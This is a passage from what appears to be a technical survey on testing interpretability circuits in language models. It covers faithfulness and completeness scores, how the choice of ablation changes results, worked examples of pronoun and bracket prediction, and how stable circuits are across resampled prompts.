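3. Missing parts: look for combinations of components outside the graph whose removal changes the output, and for prompts on which the graph and the model disagree.
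4. Stability: draw the graph again with other prompts, random seeds and kinds of ablation.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turn such criteria into formal statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Most published scores come from the first check.

### Sufficiency depends on the ablation

The usual measure of sufficiency is a faithfulness score. In its simplest form, it is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

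faithfulness = 100 × m(C) / m(M)

Here m(C) is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(M) is the full model's logit difference. MIB uses the normalised version, which first subtracts m(∅), the logit difference with everything ablated, from both m(C) and m(M).

Suppose the full logit difference is 4, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from a component outside it. Averaged over many prompts, the circuit supplies 0 and the outside component supplies 1. On the contrasting prompt, the circuit supplies −3 and the outside component supplies −1. The same circuit then gets the following scores.

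| Replacement value | m(C) | m(∅) | Simple score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Contrasting prompt | 2 | −4 | 50% | 75% |

None of these scores is a mistake. With average values, the outside component keeps supplying its usual 1, so the circuit doesn't have to. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation. They list six choices a researcher makes, including which replacement value to use, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and which tokens to ablate at. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. When they varied the choices on published circuits, the scores often changed significantly.

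The direction of patching matters too. If a researcher runs the contrasting prompt and restores the circuit's components to their clean values, the restored signal can reach the output through edges that aren't in the circuit. Running the clean prompt and ablating every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

Sometimes the choice of replacement value in an ablation makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that infers from examples that it should add 1 to every sum. Ablating the attention heads the paper identified returned the model to ordinary addition on every problem, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the problem.

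*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends using average values instead of stricter tests, arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a good score is unlikely to be an accident. VPD's graphs are a reason not to rely on this argument. On the prompt "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability that each of two graphs gives "her" under the three kinds of mask from the previous section. The smaller graph came from pruning with the importance values alone as masks, and the larger from pruning with random and adversarial masks.

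| Masks | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importance values | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Under the first two kinds of mask, both graphs give "her" a much higher probability than the model they are supposed to explain. The pruning procedure rewards a high probability for "her", not agreement with the original model's 0.586. The six subcomponents can make "her" the top prediction when nearly everything else is removed, but they don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. A researcher who treats any score above the model's as a pass will miss this.

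An average score can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification with average values and got a normalised faithfulness of 0.956. Yet when the full model chose the wrong name, the circuit made the same error only 15.2% of the time. This circuit and three found automatically all kept at least 97% of the model's correct choices but at most 42% of its errors, so whatever causes most of the errors probably lies outside them. On the docstring task, however, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors, a slightly higher share than it did of the correct choices.

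### Necessity and redundant parts

For the second check, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the normalised formula with the circuit removed instead of kept:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. This is a third meaning of "completeness", unrelated to the graph score above or to the property of integrated gradients. In the earlier model y = A OR B, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst score.

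Ameisen and colleagues consider strict necessity too demanding, since several mechanisms often contribute to one behaviour in parallel. That is a fair reason to call A a mechanism, but not to present it as the whole circuit.

To find out whether each part of a circuit is needed, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* looks for a set K of other heads to remove first, so that removing head v then makes a large difference:

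|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

With A and B both in the circuit, removing A does nothing until B is in K.

If ablating a circuit would break almost any behaviour, then breaking the one under study is weak evidence for the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all its random sets. This is a useful minimum test, but an easy one to pass, because a random set of edges may not even connect the prompt to the output. The next example shows why it also helps to check what the model predicts after the ablation.

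### A closing bracket

Given "< u , v", VPD's 67-million-parameter model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. This prediction requires information about which kind of bracket is open. The researchers kept the decomposition fixed and pruned it for this one prediction, again in two ways.

Pruning with the importance values as masks left 14 subcomponents. They suggest a simple mechanism in which attention in layer 2 carries information about "<" forward and neurons in layers 2 and 3 turn it into a prediction of ">". These subcomponents predict ">" correctly under the same lenient masks but fail completely under adversarial masks. Pruning with random and adversarial masks left 158 subcomponents, many of them specialised for brackets and other delimiters.

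The researchers then removed the larger graph's layer 1 attention outputs at the token "v" and compared three runs.

| Run | Probability of ">" after the removal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 (0.547 before) |
| Larger graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Larger graph, importance values as masks | about 1.000 |

The original model needs these subcomponents, and the adversarial run shows the same thing. From the lenient run alone, a researcher would conclude that layer 1's attention doesn't matter here. So the lenient masks make a small graph look better than it is, and they also lead to a wrong conclusion about part of a larger one.

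The result doesn't show that the adversarial graph is complete, since a longer search might find more harmful masks. The most direct evidence in the table is the drop from 0.547 to 0.015, which was measured without masks on the rest of the model.

What the model predicts after part of the graph is removed helps to distinguish specific roles from general damage. When the researchers removed the graph's layer 2 attention outputs, the probability of ">" fell to 0.02, but that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but of the wrong kind. In layer 3, removing all but one of the graph's attention outputs lowered the probability of ">" only to 0.498. Removing the last one as well destroyed the prediction, but probably because that output sets the typical size of the activations, not because it carries information about brackets.

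### Would the same circuit appear again?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and ran the whole search again on each. To compare two circuits they use the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

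In one study, circuits found with EAP-IG had an average overlap of about 0.56. Two circuits with 100 edges each have this overlap if they share 72 edges, because together they contain 128 distinct edges. The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
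|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement, one of the three tasks. The paper lists errors by task for one Llama model, and the circuits for subject–verb agreement disagreed with that model on about three-quarters of the prompts.

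Errors in individual attribution scores cause only part of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for completing a range of years with a later year. The versions differed in how they averaged scores and what they used as replacement values. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their errors were almost identical, at 0.20 and 0.19, so a researcher can't use the sufficiency test to decide which one to publish.

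Some of the other instability is less worrying. Two circuits for indirect object identification in the same model had an overlap of 0.071. But all the circuits for this task were tiny and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would have failed the first check anyway.

Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamplings, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that this measure counts every edge equally, so overlap could be low even if a few strong edges recur in every run and only the weak ones vary. Reporting how often each edge appears would show whether there are such recurring edges. They also note that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally right, because noise could cause it too.

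The six subcomponents VPD found for "The princess lost" also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", but a circuit that carries over to a new prompt can still be incomplete. If the components are learned, the researcher should also repeat the decomposition with different random seeds, since VPD's subcomponents differ considerably between seeds.

### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs mainly by changing features and observing the effect on the original model. They usually change a group of related features at once, setting each to the negative of its normal activation. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing "ends in 9"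 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of the ablations. This is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the original model, which partly answers the objection that they describe only a substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* itself notes that researchers measure the effects of such interventions in the original model's output.

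The tests are easier to pass than they look, though. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. With attention frozen, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the later effects, on C and on the token, really test the graph. They also intervene at whichever layer gives the largest effect, and often have to push features well below zero to change the output. Because they freeze attention in the original model too, the 0.72 excludes effects that work by changing where the model attends.

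The replacement model's predictions get worse the more layers a perturbation passes through. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Errors then compounded from layer to layer, and the predicted size of the effect became especially unreliable. A long chain of edges therefore needs more testing than a short one.

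### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses about particular pathways rather than as finished circuits. They deliberately don't measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

This is a good defence if the hypothesis could turn out to be wrong. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan rhymes. They set two conditions in advance: a feature for the rhyming word has to be active before the model writes the word, and changing that feature has to affect whether the model writes the word. Omitting most of the computation from the graph doesn't make either condition easier to meet.

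The 14 subcomponents in the failed bracket graph were a poor account of the whole computation, but they were still useful for choosing the next experiment. The graph's two strongest edges to ">" came from two subcomponents in the neuron layers. Removing one of them from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, and removing the other lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046, with much of the difference going to other delimiters.
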